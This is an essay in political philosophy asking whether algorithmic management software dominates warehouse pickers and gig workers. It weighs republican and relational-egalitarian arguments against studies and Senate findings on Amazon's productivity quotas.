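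Sparks and Jayaram make this argument only about governments, but extending it to employers seems natural. A picker whose team leader writes her up can tell him that he saw the blocked aisle and wrote her up anyway, and he has to work with her again the next day. If the software issues the warning, she has nobody to tell. If the team leader merely passes it on, he is like Sparks and Jayaram's junior bureaucrat, whom people can complain to but can't fairly blame.

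The extension has two weak points. First, public officials are supposed to serve the citizens they judge, whereas a manager works for the owners and may owe the picker less of a hearing. Second, many workers can't safely reproach a human boss either. Anderson writes that American employers who are determined to keep out unions will fire people for mentioning one. Software therefore takes little from workers who never dared to answer back, and more from those in small teams or with a union behind them who did.

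Judgment on ride-hailing apps is partly mutual, because drivers rate passengers too. But a passenger with a bad rating risks losing a ride, while a driver with one risks losing her living. Drivers' ratings also don't affect the people who write the pricing rules.

### Where the two cases part

Anderson herself says that workers under private government lack republican freedom, and in most workplaces republicans and relational egalitarians will object to much the same things. Two hypothetical workplaces show how their objections differ.

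In the first case, a canteen screen ranks sixty pickers by yesterday's speed and shows the slowest ten in red. The managers who put it up aren't ranked. A collective agreement, which the union can enforce, forbids managers to use the list for pay, shifts or discipline. A republican will find little wrong here, because the company can't use the list to impose any penalty on the slowest pickers beyond embarrassment, if that counts as one. A relational egalitarian sees a woman eating her lunch under a sign that she is among the worst, and colleagues who stop asking her opinion.

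In the second, twelve couriers run a co-operative. They earn the same, vote on the routes and treat one another as equals. Ben drafted the founding papers and included a clause that lets him expel any member without giving a reason. He has never used it, and the others don't know it exists. A republican would say that Ben dominates the other eleven, just as Marta's employer would have dominated her even if she had never heard of the setting.

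Relational egalitarians would probably disagree with one another about Ben. Anderson's SSRC essay defines unequal relations as lasting practices in which some people interact with others as inferiors, and nobody in the co-operative does that. Sparks and Jayaram quote Vincent Chiao, who holds that slavery is wrong because the law declares the slave to be less than the master's equal, not because the master can interfere. On that view too, Ben's secret does not seem to have demeaned anyone. Kolodny would object to the unequal power itself, though the couriers' equality in everything else might make it less objectionable.

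The two objections call for different remedies. The collective agreement meets the republican objection but leaves the screen on the wall. Taking the screen down would remove the insult, but in a warehouse without the agreement, the company would still have the same power to dismiss people.

### Must large organisations rank people?

A manager might object that nobody can run a warehouse of a thousand people without ranks and appraisals. Kolodny asks the broader question of whether large, complex societies, which need specialised roles and concentrated power, can keep people equal in standing, and treats it as one of the first questions of politics.

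Anderson largely grants the manager's premise. Some New England factories between the Civil War and the First World War relied on independent contractors instead of giving orders to employees. The contractors hoarded information, wore out the machines and coordinated badly, and ordinary hierarchical firms replaced them. She replies that a hierarchy of offices doesn't require "that higher officeholders must be unaccountable to the governed". A team leader's job can include telling pickers what to do during a shift without making the team leader a superior person, and the pickers can still have a say in how the job is done.

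How much say workers should have is a harder question. *Equality, efficiency and hierarchy in the workplace* (Motchoulski 2024) considers firms in which workers share control at the top and ordinary hierarchy continues below. Motchoulski doubts that this is enough. Individual decisions about breaks, schedules and assignments matter little, but together they fill a working life, and influential workers can dominate their colleagues too. Sharing those decisions would reduce output somewhat. Motchoulski treats that loss as a reason to tolerate some hierarchy, but not as a justification for it, and argues that firms are now so hierarchical that the benefits of the next steps towards equality would outweigh the loss. Whether that is true of a particular firm depends partly on how much output it would lose.

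The reply about offices does not fully cover software rankings. The pickers in first and fifty-eighth place hold the same office, so the canteen screen ranks persons, and a firm that wants the screen needs a separate justification. Finding out who needs training does not require it, because the firm can compare each picker with a standard and tell her the result in private. Managers may say that open competition makes everyone faster, and there is a respectable defence of some rankings. Wolff writes in *Equality and Hierarchy* that liberal egalitarians commonly accept hierarchies of esteem that lead only to praise or admiration for qualities people value. A monthly notice naming the five best pickers might qualify, but showing ten names in red is hard to describe as admiration.

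## The defence: fixed rules and freedom to leave

A person can accept that nobody should live at a boss's mercy and still defend software that manages people. One defence is that software takes power away from bosses because it applies the same rule to everyone. The other is that a boss has no real power over workers who can easily leave. Philosophers mostly developed these defences from republican and egalitarian premises, so pointing out that a kindly master still dominates his slaves doesn't refute them.

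### Software as a limit on bosses

In a warehouse without scanners, a team leader might decide who gets the light goods near the door and who carries paint tins all day, so the pickers laugh at his jokes to stay in his favour. If the firm then installs software that gives each item to whoever is nearest, the team leader loses that power and the pickers no longer need to please him.

Sparks and Jayaram make this argument about government. Republicans value the rule of law because it stops officials from treating citizens as they please. But somebody has to apply the law, and vague laws leave that person a choice. A police officer who may search people on "reasonable suspicion" still decides whom to search. Pettit thinks such discretion is harmless if citizens can contest the decision, have good grounds to trust the official, share equally in influence over the law, and can accept the reasons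 behind it. In his view, someone who loses out under those conditions has merely had "tough luck". Sparks and Jayaram suspect that anyone searched without their consent will disagree.

They give three reasons for preferring "rule by automation", which replaces the official's discretion with an automated process. First, a program has no will or intentions, and on Pettit's account only an agent can dominate anyone. Second, a program follows its rule without case-by-case discretion, so the outcome doesn't depend on who is on duty, and people who know the rule can plan around it. Third, nobody has to please a program, since it has no moods and doesn't notice deference.

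A similar argument appeals to equality. Kolodny has written favourably of inherited laws, arguing that the dead people who made them cannot be anyone's social superiors. Sparks and Jayaram say the same of programs. A program may interpret a rule unreasonably if its designers built it badly, but it can't do so in bad faith.

The obvious objection is that a program may simply carry out its owner's will. Sparks and Jayaram reply that even then, people are better off under general rules than under an official who decides case by case. They quote Lovett, who says that people under public rules know where they stand and needn't "curry favor" with the powerful.

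This reply is convincing, but mostly because the rule is fixed, and a firm can have a fixed rule without software. A canteen notice saying that ten idle minutes bring a warning would help the pickers in the same way, if team leaders stuck to it. Software can also put workers back under case-by-case decisions instead of fixed rules. When an app works out a separate price for each driver and each trip, its drivers face a new decision every few minutes.

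Employers who score every call in a call centre also defend the practice as consistent. Suppose an agent handles 90% of her calls well, and a supervisor listens to five of her calls each month. In roughly one month a year, at least two of the five will be bad, and she will appear to handle at least 40% of her calls badly. Scoring every call removes this bad luck and stops a hostile supervisor from picking out her worst five. It doesn't remove errors that the software makes consistently. If the software misclassifies her accent as impatience, it will do so on all her calls, and averaging them won't correct the error.

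### Do workers prefer software to a manager?

Some workers see algorithms as fairer than managers, at least for handing out tasks. UCLA Anderson Review's *Startling Productivity Leap* describes a 2019 experiment by Bing Bai and colleagues in a warehouse of the Chinese retailer Alibaba. For two weeks, half of 50 pickers received their lists of items from a manager, and the other half got theirs by scanning a bar code. An algorithm had set every list. The pickers who believed an algorithm had set their lists rated the process as fairer and were 15.6% to 17.9% more productive, depending on what the researchers controlled for. The gain was largest among pickers who said they were especially sensitive to fairness. A second field experiment gave similar results.

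The pickers seem to have suspected managers of favouritism, since they thought equally hard lists were less fair when a manager handed them over. But before the experiment, they had taken printed lists from a pile on a table. Part of the difference in perceived fairness may come from resentment that a manager now handed out the lists, rather than from a preference for algorithms. The experiment also changed only what the pickers believed, because the managers had no say over the lists in either group.

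A later experiment suggests that such feelings are a poor guide to how well software treats people. In *Experimental Evidence That AI-Managed Workers Tolerate Lower Pay Without Demotivation*, Dong, Brinkmann and colleagues (2025) hired 382 players of the video game Minecraft to make iron pickaxes. After each of three ten-minute rounds, a manager rated the player as a beginner (which paid nothing), intermediate (20 cents) or advanced (50 cents). Some players had a human manager, and others had an AI manager that rated them by human-defined rules based on how fast they progressed towards the pickaxe.

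The human managers paid an average of 29 cents a round and the rule-based AI paid 18, about 40% less. Players would have earned about 28 cents under their own ratings of their skill. Yet players under the AI felt just as fairly treated and stayed just as motivated as those under human managers. A rating below a player's own estimate felt clearly unfair when it came from a human manager, but less so when it came from the AI. Low ratings felt unfair again when human managers gave them after seeing the AI's recommendations. Dong and colleagues suggest that people see less disrespect in an impersonal system, and they warn of "silent exploitation".

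The effect has limits. A second AI, which had learned from online workers' ratings of gameplay videos, paid only 11 cents, and players found it less fair and were less motivated. The players were also mostly young men in a job that lasted about 40 minutes, and they couldn't talk to one another. Even so, the result makes workers' belief that a system is fair weaker evidence that it is fair, and the anger that a mean human boss provokes is one of the things that restrains him.

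Other experiments have produced mixed results on how workers feel. *AI and jobs. A review of theory, estimates, and evidence* (2025) describes a field experiment with online workers that found no significant difference between AI and human managers in performance, motivation or perceived fairness. It also describes five studies in which people felt lower in status under an algorithmic manager, including live sessions with a manager built on GPT-3, an early language model. A relational egalitarian would take that feeling seriously even if pay were identical. Breaking promises may also make algorithmic managers seem less fair. In one study in *When algorithmic managers fail to fulfill their promises* (2026), people saw algorithmic managers that had broken promises as more rigid, and those who saw more rigidity tended to find the outcome less fair.

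Polls show that few people want software as their only boss. In a March 2026 Quinnipiac University poll, 80% of Americans were unwilling to have an AI program as a direct supervisor that assigned their tasks and schedules, and 15% were willing, according to Power Systems Design. HR Dive reports a survey by Resume Now, a CV-writing service, in which two-thirds of workers thought AI-led management would make work fairer and more efficient, but 62% would rather report to a human. These answers are compatible, because a worker may want a machine to assign shifts and a person to talk to when her child is ill.

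### Would a private employer pass the test?

Following Pettit, Sparks and Jayaram hold that an automated system reduces domination only if the people subject to the rules have equal influence over who makes them and can contest decisions, and if the system uses only reasons everyone can accept.

Sparks and Jayaram give the example of a bank that uses an algorithm to decide who gets a loan. Customers have no say in who runs the bank and can't contest its decisions, and the algorithm doesn't rely on reasons they could all accept. Such an algorithm only passes on the will of its creators, even if it always treats identical applicants alike. Hamilton thinks AI threatens republican freedom but finds no real conflict with Sparks and Jayaram, because they defend automation only under the right conditions.

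Most private employers do little better than the bank on equal influence. Pickers don't choose the managers who set the idle-time threshold, and their votes in general elections affect it only remotely.

The chance to contest decisions varies more. A picker can explain a gap to her team leader, while a courier may get a template email. Sparks and Jayaram would let people appeal to a person or to another automated system. They admit that an appeal to a person brings discretion back, but think automation still helps because the first decision has consequences even if someone later reverses it.

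A warehouse can offer several reasons that pickers would probably accept, for example that the lorry leaves at six or that the shortest route means less walking for everyone. A driver seems much less likely to accept a pay offer based on a prediction of how little she personally will take.

So a typical employer's system fails much as the bank's does, and the failure matters more because a bank decides on a loan once, while a warehouse picker follows a scanner's instructions all day. An employer's system could pass if elected representatives agreed the formula with managers and a joint panel heard appeals. But the workers' protection would then come from the agreement and the panel, which could provide it with or without software.

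Lovett's followers might set a lower standard and ask only that the rules be public and reliably enforced, whoever wrote them. On either standard, the defence depends on the factual claim that the software leaves the people in charge less room to treat workers as they please. That would be false if managers could quietly adjust the numbers or the firm could change the target at will. *Fulfillment of the Work Games* (2025) reports that warehouse managers can still intervene in workers' metrics, and that workers feel subordinate to both the managers and the algorithm.

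A defender of private firms might also ask why an employer should have to meet conditions that Pettit designed for states. People can rarely leave a state without giving up a great deal, but a customer turned down by one bank can try another.

### Leaving as the cure

Pettit makes a similar argument about jobs in his 2006 article *Freedom in the Market*. In a well-functioning labour market, he argues, a worker who suffered arbitrary interference could simply move to another employer. Kandiyali calls this position centrist republicanism. It requires substantial redistribution so that all citizens are economically independent, but it does not oppose private property as such. In 2007, Pettit wrote that the most effective protection for workers would be the ability to quit and live on an unconditional basic income from the state.

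In *Market Freedom as Antipower*, the political theorist Robert Taylor (2013) thinks republicans should go further and celebrate competitive markets for the same reason they celebrate the rule of law. Taylor begins with the opposite of competition, a labour market with only one employer, which economists call a monopsony. The Anaconda copper company came close to having a monopsony in Butte, Montana.

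A monopsony holds wages down because raising the offer to attract one more worker can mean raising everyone's pay. Suppose a mine employs ten men at £100 a day and would have to offer £104 to attract an eleventh. If it pays everyone the same, hiring him costs £144, his own £104 plus £4 more for each of the other ten. The mine won't hire him even if his work would bring in £130. He stays unemployed, and the ten who have jobs know that they have nowhere else to go. Their manager can refuse them lunch breaks or treat them even worse. If the mine pays them more than it has to, Taylor calls the extra a kind of charity, which insults men who have already been harmed.

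Now suppose there are many mines and workers lose nothing by moving between them. A mine that pays less than the going rate loses its workers, and so does one with a bullying foreman. Pettit once defined domination as the capacity to interfere "with impunity and at will". Taylor argues that these employers have no such capacity, because supply and demand set the wage and any employer who deviates from it loses money. Employers would rarely lose many workers, since they would treat people well to keep them.

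Managers would still tell people what to do. Taylor compares this to ordering *omakase* in a sushi restaurant, where the chef chooses the meal. The chef doesn't dominate the diner, because she expects to enjoy the meal, she can eat elsewhere next time, and both understand the limits of the chef's discretion, so he won't serve her a burrito. In Taylor's view, a job is similar if the worker expects the wage to outweigh the unpleasantness of taking orders, has plenty of other options, and works under a manager constrained by contract and custom.

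Taylor also wants employers to be free to dismiss people without giving a reason. This follows from the argument, because losing a job does little harm when an equally good one is available nearby. Where no such job exists, employers can use the same freedom against workers, so Taylor insists that the policies belong together: strong competition law, public information about jobs, relocation vouchers, grants to start a business or retrain, and perhaps a basic income. Weakening the unions without the other policies could leave workers more exposed than before. In a later essay, *Commercial Republicanism* (Niskanen Center, 2019), Taylor says that a formal right to quit, such as employment at will, can disadvantage workers because it also lets employers threaten to fire the most vulnerable. To show why competition law is needed, Taylor cites Google, Apple, Intel and Adobe, which had colluded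 not to solicit one another's employees.

Hsieh argues that relying on exit alone is unsafe, and that workers should also have a voice in the firm through a right to contest managers' decisions. Taylor accepts such a right for places like Butte if the state can't create competition there, but otherwise prefers exit, because a union with a monopoly on labour can dominate too. Lovett adds that a state strong enough to police every workplace might itself become a source of domination. These are reasonable worries about very powerful unions and states, but they are weak objections to a modest right to see and question the formula behind a warning.

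The labour republicans object that a worker who leaves one master still has to find another, which is the dependence that Gourevitch called structural domination. Bryan (2022), in *Structural Domination and Freedom in the Labor Market*, notes that the idea is central to radical republicanism but remains undertheorised. Taylor can answer in principle that a high enough basic income would let people leave the labour market altogether. No country pays its working-age adults that much, so the answer protects nobody yet, though it does give governments a goal.

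Software causes a different problem for the exit argument. Taylor likens a market wage to a law because it is public and the same for everyone. Personalised pay, in which software sets each offer and may vary it by worker, is neither. Taylor discusses a monopsonist that pays each worker the least he would accept. In the mine example, such an employer would hire the eleventh man, because it would no longer have to raise everyone else's pay, but no miner would be better off than if he had turned the job down. Taylor calls this perfect wage discrimination "extremely unlikely" because employers rarely know so much about their workers. But a platform that records every offer a driver accepts or refuses could estimate the least she would take much better than a mine owner could.

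### The argument from flexibility

Platforms can argue that their workers can leave more easily than any others, since a driver can switch off the app at any moment and switch on a rival's. They also say that drivers value this freedom highly.

In *The Value of Flexible Work* (2019), M. Keith Chen and colleagues used Uber's records to estimate the least that drivers would accept for working each hour of the week. A driver who would work an hour on Tuesday evening for $12 and makes $20 gains a surplus of $8. If a fixed shift also made her drive during the school run, when she would want $40, she would lose $20 on that hour. Adding up such gains and losses, they estimated that drivers got more than twice the surplus they would have had under less flexible arrangements. Chen had worked for Uber. The records also date from the mid-2010s, so the figure doesn't show what drivers gain under today's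 pay systems. But it is good evidence that drivers then cared about choosing their hours, and critics of the platforms shouldn't dismiss it.

More recent evidence from India is mixed. For *The Algorithmic-Human Manager*, Kumar and Narayanan (2026) interviewed 16 gig workers and 21 executives, business leaders and worker advocates. One of the 21 said that competition keeps platforms honest, because workers who use several apps will leave for a better offer. Joining is easy, and new workers can start earning within hours. After failing to find customers by handing out visiting cards, an unemployed electrician joined a platform and can now provide for his family and pay off his debt. But many of the workers had few other viable options, and the platform was not their first choice. Kumar and Narayanan also cite a 2024 survey by Janpahal in which 85% of gig workers reported working more than eight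 hours a day. People who work such hours may still like choosing when to start, but they depend on the app for a living.

During the research, quick-commerce couriers in Delhi went on strike because the company had cut their pay while new recruits earned more for the same work. They switched off their accounts together, some couriers whose pay hadn't changed joined them, and the company raised its rates. Their power came from switching off at the same time, which is closer to a union's strategy than to Taylor's, although one case can't show that couriers who left one by one would have failed.

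Kumar and Narayanan also propose a public digital system, the Unified Workers Interface, that would let workers move their ratings and work history from one platform to another. Taylor should welcome it, because it is harder for drivers to leave a platform if they have to start again without a rating.

The exit defence depends on the factual claim that workers can refuse a task or leave an employer without losing too much, and can find something comparable elsewhere. The flexibility evidence doesn't establish this, and in one respect it counts against it. If a driver highly values flexible hours and only one app offers them, she loses a lot by leaving, so the company can worsen her terms considerably before she goes. Her taste for flexibility gives no company power over her if three apps compete for her. A better test is what happens when one company cuts its pay and its rivals don't. Taylor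 is right about that market if most of the company's drivers soon leave. If they complain but keep driving, the company has power over them, even if they choose their hours freely.

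## Who holds the power when no manager decides?

One man, the owner, could take away Marta's Saturday shift with one switch. In a large warehouse, a formula may raise a picker's target overnight without anyone at the company choosing or even seeing the new number. Republican theorists then have to say whose power the picker is under.

On Pettit's account, the power must belong to an agent, meaning someone who can act intentionally on beliefs and desires, and that agent must be able to interfere intentionally in another person's choices. Sparks and Jayaram explain that this condition separates domination from the effects of nature and chance. A flood that closes the warehouse may cost the picker a week's pay, but it doesn't dominate her. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy likewise calls domination a social complaint, one that people always make against other people. If the overnight rise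 is more like a flood than an order, the picker may be badly off without anyone dominating her.

### Six candidates

| Candidate | Able to change the rule? | Acts intentionally? | Can workers reach them? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Line managers | Rarely, though some can waive a warning | Yes | Yes, every shift |
| The employing firm or platform | Yes, unless a vendor controls the setting | Yes, if it is organised to decide and act as one | Through managers, a union or a help page |
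| The software's vendor | Often, through updates and default settings | Yes, though perhaps with no particular workplace in mind | Almost never |
| Customers who give ratings | No | Yes, one at a time | Only during the job |
| The software | Only within limits that people set | Not in the ordinary case | They can enter data, but can't call it to account |
| The economy | Nobody can change it alone | No | Only through politics |

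A picker will probably blame her team leader first. *On the Source, Site, and Modes of Domination* (Blunt, 2015) describes a university administrator who turns a student away because the law bars members of the student's church. Blunt calls her an "agent of domination", because she keeps the system going, but not a "dominating agent", because she has no discretion over whom to admit. The same is true of a team leader who must pass on every warning. A team leader who can delete idle time for the pickers he likes has some dominating power of his own.

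Christian List and Pettit argue that a group can be an agent if its members are organised to act on common beliefs and intentions. In the Stanford Encyclopedia's example, students who all despise their professor are just a collection of individuals, but they become a group agent if they agree to drive him out after one more surprise quiz. A firm with directors, a budget and a chain of command clearly qualifies. Muldoon and Raekstad treat a platform's owners and managers together as the group agent, which seems right for directors and senior managers. Including every owner is less convincing, since someone who holds a few shares through a pension fund may not know that the firm uses such software.

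Many firms buy or rent their software, so a vendor may also hold some power over their workers. Maas (2022), in *Machine learning and power relations*, argues that the developers of a machine-learning system and the organisation that uses it both have power over the people it assesses. Maas starts from Cristiano Castelfranchi's account of dependence, in which X depends on Y, and Y has power over X, if X can reach a goal only through something Y can do. A loan applicant depends on the bank's approval and, because the bank relies on risk-scoring software, also on the people who built it. A picker likewise depends on the vendor's engineers for a target she can meet.

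People can depend on others without being dominated by them, as they do with bakers. Maas argues that developers are largely unaccountable, partly because opaque systems that learn from data make it hard to say who is responsible for a result. Maas (2025), in *Freedom in the Digital Age*, adds that wider social structures give developers more power and make it harder for the people affected to challenge them.

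So many people help to build such a system that each one's influence may seem negligible. Maas answers that together they do have power. This works for a vendor's staff, who share a common management. It works less well for the wider group Maas counts as developers, which includes outside experts, or for people who wrote open-source code used in the product. These wider groups have never agreed on anything, so they are not agents by List and Pettit's standard. Instead, the vendor and the employer each seem to hold some power, in proportions that depend largely on their contract.

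Customers have less power than it may seem. Suppose a platform reviews any driver whose average rating falls below 4.7, and an angry passenger gives one star. A driver with 500 ratings averaging 4.8 drops to 4.79, but a driver with 20 ratings and the same average drops to 4.62. So one passenger can endanger a newcomer's job while barely affecting an experienced driver, but only because the platform chose the threshold and the way it averages ratings. Customers have more control on Amazon Mechanical Turk, where they post the tasks themselves. A worker there may do a few minutes' work for each of hundreds of customers. Muldoon and Raekstad think this arrangement needs a separate analysis.

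The software is the least likely to hold the power if, as Sparks and Jayaram believe, it has no will. They make an exception for a highly advanced AI with something equivalent to a will, a possibility they considered remote in 2022. It is less remote now that AI agents can pursue a goal through many steps on their own. If such a system counted as an agent, it would be an additional master, but a firm that could change its goal or switch it off would still have power over the workers.

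William Clare Roberts reads Marx as describing domination by market forces, because producers must do whatever is most profitable or lose out to those who do. A warehouse manager might similarly say that competitors forced the target up. Pettit and Lovett would reply that agents dominate people through markets and other systems, but that the systems themselves dominate no one. The manager's claim can also be tested. If two rival warehouses in the same town both survive with different targets, say 85 and 100 items an hour, competition didn't force either target. If every firm with a lower target goes bankrupt, the manager has a point, and the pickers would do better to ask legislators for a limit that binds all the firms.

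### The choice to install the software and keep it

Muldoon and Raekstad argue that even if the software someday needs little or no human intervention, the bosses' decision to introduce it and keep it in place is what matters morally. Similarly, a landlord who installs a lock that automatically shuts out tenants who are behind on their rent is still responsible for shutting them out.

Keeping the software matters at least as much as installing it. The managers who installed it may have left years ago, but their successors pay for the licence and could cancel it.

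Blunt's thought experiment about a dead legislator is a hard test for this answer. The legislator gives a country apartheid laws and then dies. Machines enforce the laws impartially, and nobody can reprogram them. Blunt can't find anyone who dominates the disadvantaged group, because the machines have no will, the legislator is dead, and the privileged group has no more influence over the laws than anyone else. Blunt tentatively suggests that this could be "pure" systemic domination, in which a system dominates people without a dominator.

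Muldoon and Raekstad count this as algorithmic domination, but take no position on whether only agents can dominate. The case fits their definition but not their explanation of what happens at work, because no bosses are left to keep the machines running. Either the domination ended when the legislator died, although nothing in his subjects' lives changed that day, or it continued and domination doesn't require a living agent.

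Lovett defends the agency condition with a story about an island where slavery is legal. One night all the slave owners realise that slavery is wrong, and they leave for good. The law remains, but Lovett says that nobody dominates the former slaves, since nobody is left who could interfere with them. The story is persuasive largely because the interference ended when the owners left, whereas the legislator's machines keep interfering.

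A closer comparison is a minefield left by an army that has since disbanded. The army wronged the villagers who can't use the field, but they are no longer at anyone's mercy, and there is nobody whose favour they could try to win. Pettit could say the same about the legislator's subjects, who would then be suffering the effects of an old injustice. This description seems more natural, but the choice makes little practical difference, because either way someone should disable the machines if they can.

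An employer can nearly always stop using a program, even if its vendor has gone bankrupt and nobody understands its code, although replacing it may be expensive. As long as the employer can stop using it, Muldoon and Raekstad's answer holds, and the dead legislator is more a problem for the definition of domination than for workplaces.

### The mugger in the park

Gädeke examines the agency condition by asking whether an agent with power is enough for domination. *Does a Mugger Dominate?* describes a mugger who points a gun at a visitor in a park and demands valuables. Pettit says that the mugger dominates the visitor, while Gädeke says that it depends on the society around the park.

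In a society that treats mugging women as normal and rarely punishes it, a mugger dominates the women he has noticed. He doesn't dominate the men, though he could overpower them too, because the authorities would punish him for mugging them. In an equal society he would still endanger everybody, but he wouldn't dominate them, because domination depends on unequal standing, which laws and customs create. Gädeke therefore describes domination as a position that someone occupies, whether they welcome its privileges or resent them.

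Women in a sexist society have inferior standing even when no mugger is around. A woman who avoids men altogether still lives under norms she has no say in. Gädeke calls this systemic domination. Countless "peripheral agents" keep the norms going through their everyday behaviour, but none of them needs to be her master.

Nobody sets the pace of a warehouse picker who is between jobs, but whichever warehouse hires her will have the right to do so. On Gädeke's view, she may already suffer systemic domination. Pettit would say that until she takes a job, she is only at risk of domination.

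Defenders of the agency condition reply that without a dominator, there is only misfortune or some other kind of injustice. Lovett points out that domination need not be the only concept for criticising institutions, so a rule can be unfair without dominating anyone. Looking for an agent also has a practical use, because workers who know who has the power know whom to hold in check. Gädeke would answer that punishing individual wrongdoers leaves in place the norms that empower the next ones.

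Pettit and Gädeke disagree more about the park than about the warehouse. An employer is an organised agent backed by law, so it can dominate workers on both accounts. The two disagree mainly about workers who currently have no employer and about rules that nobody can change.

### Malice and responsibility

None of these accounts requires ill will. In a passage that Gädeke quotes, Pettit writes that people can dominate others "without necessarily wishing for domination or even approving of it". To dominate others, an agent must be able to interfere intentionally, but need not want to hurt anyone.

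Some philosophers think this pays too little attention to attitudes. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, Melvin Rogers draws on nineteenth-century black American republicans to argue that outside checks are necessary but not sufficient, because people also object to a culture that values them less. A firm's attitude may therefore be a separate wrong, even if it isn't what makes the firm dominant.

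Having power over people is different from being responsible for harming them. Someone who inherited a warehouse this morning has power over the pickers but hasn't yet done anything blameworthy. A builder who fixes scaffolding badly is to blame if it injures a passer-by, but doesn't dominate that person. So the fact that nobody intended harm doesn't settle whether anyone had power or whether anyone was at fault.

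### An update that nobody noticed

Suppose a warehouse with 200 pickers rents its software from a vendor. Each month, the software sets the target at the speed that 80% of the pickers reached the month before, currently 90 items an hour. The vendor then changes the default from 80% to 70% because several other clients wanted higher targets. The target rises to 96. If everyone works as before, 60 pickers now miss it instead of 40. Amira, who picks 93 items an hour, gets a warning. Nobody at the warehouse read the release notes that listed the change, and the team leaders assume that the pickers have slowed down.

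At first, the firm is negligent. It disciplines people based on a number, so it should notice when the number changes. In the fifth week, an operations manager discovers the new default and leaves it alone because it causes her no trouble. The firm is now indifferent, because it knows about the problem and gives the pickers' interests no weight. In the third month, the finance director sees that the same orders take fewer hours and asks the operations manager to keep the setting. From then on, the firm is deliberately profiting from a foreseeable effect and can no longer blame the vendor. Nobody shows malice towards Amira at any stage.

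A vendor that tightens the threshold for alerts should expect more workers to get into trouble, even if it can't predict which ones. Sparks and Jayaram accept that designers are sometimes justified in saying they couldn't have known what would happen, but that would be a poor excuse for the vendor in this warehouse.

During the first weeks, the firm benefited without doing anything. The political theorist Brian Barry argued that getting what you want without intervening is not evidence of power, so on his view the firm may have been lucky. Abizadeh (2025), in *Elicitory Structural Power and Agential Power*, defends the idea that agents can have structural power, but accepts that it conflicts with the intuition that agents' power works only through their intentional actions. Whichever view is right, the firm could have set the target at 80, 96 or 110 all along.

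For this reason, Pettit's account implies that the firm dominated Amira both before and after the update. The firm didn't know about the new default, but it knew it could set targets, and she had no control over how it did so. The firm didn't intend the increase at first, although a team leader chose to issue each warning. The vendor dominates her too if it knows it can change the target without the firm's consent. Muldoon and Raekstad would also focus on the firm, because it chose the software and kept it. On Blunt's account, team leaders who have no choice about the warnings are agents of domination, while whoever controls the rule is the dominating agent. Gädeke would ask why a stranger's change to a default can threaten Amira's job when nothing she does at work could threaten the stranger's. Someone who thinks only intentional interference matters would call the first few weeks a careless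 accident.

Most of the remaining disagreement about the firm and the vendor depends on facts an investigator could find. The contract would show whether the firm can refuse updates or restore the old default. If it can do so in a minute, most of the power is the firm's. If only the vendor can change the default and replacing the software would take a year, the vendor has much of the power, and a works council that can bargain only with the firm will not protect Amira well. The software's logs should show who changed the setting, when the firm first looked at it, and how long it then waited. It also matters whether Amira's complaint can reach someone with access to the setting, because a sympathetic team leader who can't change the target can do little more than pass the complaint on.

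## Do measured targets bind the employer? Evidence from warehouses

Amira did not know that her target would rise. A defender of the software could say that workers are protected by a rule they know in advance and can plan around, and that her warehouse lacked one. Warehouses are a fair place to test this defence because their targets are exact and a picker can count her own scans.

Most of the evidence concerns Amazon, which employed 39% of American warehouse workers in 2024. The Senate HELP Committee's *The "Injury-Productivity Trade-off"* (2024) describes Amazon's measures most fully. The committee's majority staff wrote it after an 18-month investigation under Senator Bernie Sanders, in which they interviewed 135 workers and obtained 285 documents from the company. It covers practices up to 2024, and Amazon disputes much of it.

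### From a scan to a warning

Amazon's software turns scans and log-ins into four measures.

| Measure | How the software computes it | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Rate | Tasks completed per hour | Up to 450 items an hour for picking, and 600 packages an hour on a machine that seals envelopes |
| Takt time | Average number of seconds between scans | 13 seconds for one worker, 7 for another |
| Unknown idle time | Time logged off without a valid reason, once it adds up to 30 minutes, or time logged on but inactive | A written warning for 34 minutes |
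| Time off task | Begins once a worker has more than an hour of unknown idle time in a shift | In 2020, it began after a gap of five minutes between scans |

The takt average covers the whole shift, including time spent stretching, clearing a jam or going to the toilet. At 13 seconds a scan, a worker makes about 2,490 scans in nine hours. A worker who loses half an hour has to average 12.3 seconds a scan for the rest of the shift to catch up.

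Amazon's corporate systems set the goals, and managers compare each day's output with them on a dashboard. The goals depend on the building, the job, the season and how many workers are available. Committee staff found that the goals change even for one job in one building, so a picker may know today's rate without being able to predict next month's.

Workers see their rates on whiteboards, workstation screens or handheld scanners, or hear them from a manager. Amazon says they can look up their own performance at any time, but some workers never learned the target they had to meet. One told the committee's staff about the "existential dread about rate when you don't know what it is". In 2024, California fined Amazon nearly $6 million over quotas at two warehouses. A worker at one of them said she got a write-up for missing the target by one point when nobody had told her what it was, according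 to SupplyChainBrain's *Amazon Fined Nearly $6M over Warehouse Quotas in California*.

At several sites, junior managers have to "audit" the slowest workers every shift. They ask a worker for her rate and the day's goal, and sometimes time each step of her task. The managers have quotas too, and must explain to their own bosses why a building fell short. A slow worker can get a written warning, then a final warning, and lose her job, though Amazon says few do.

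A case from December 2023 shows how much depends on the manager even when the software counts correctly. A worker in a very large warehouse built up 48 minutes of unknown idle time in a morning and explained that they had needed the toilet several times. The manager excused 14 minutes for walking there and back and issued a written warning for the other 34. Some warnings arrive more than ten days after the event, when workers may struggle to remember what happened, so one worker times everything on a watch and another carries a notebook.

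### A target that moves with the workers

Knowing the target protects a worker only if reaching it is enough to avoid a warning. Suppose a warehouse's software flags the slowest five of 100 pickers for a warning each week. Rosa, the sixth slowest, picks 82 items an hour, and the fifth slowest picks 80. Fearing a warning, all 100 pickers speed up by a tenth. Rosa now picks about 90, the fifth slowest picks 88, and the software flags the same five people. If Rosa had stayed at 82 while the others sped up, she would have been among the five.

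Under a fixed target of 81, the same effort would have kept at least one of the five, and perhaps all of them, from failing. Under the relative target, five people fail no matter what everyone does. The firm gets a tenth more work and Rosa is no safer, even though the rule is exact, applies to everyone and hasn't changed.

Amazon uses a similar system. It told the committee in September 2024 that it compares each worker's weekly performance with that of colleagues doing the same job in the same building. The slowest 5% "may" face discipline. The system covers entry-level workers once they have worked 160 hours, about 16 shifts.

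According to an Amazon document from 2020, the system picked out people in the bottom 5% only if they were also working at half the expected rate or less. How much this condition protected workers depends on how the expected rate was set. Suppose it was 100, and a picker working at 46 speeds up by a tenth along with everyone else, reaching 50.6. If the expected rate stays at 100, she is above half of it and the system no longer picks her out. But if it rises with the site's output to 110, half of it is 55, and she can still be picked out. The committee's staff could not establish whether the condition still applied in 2024.

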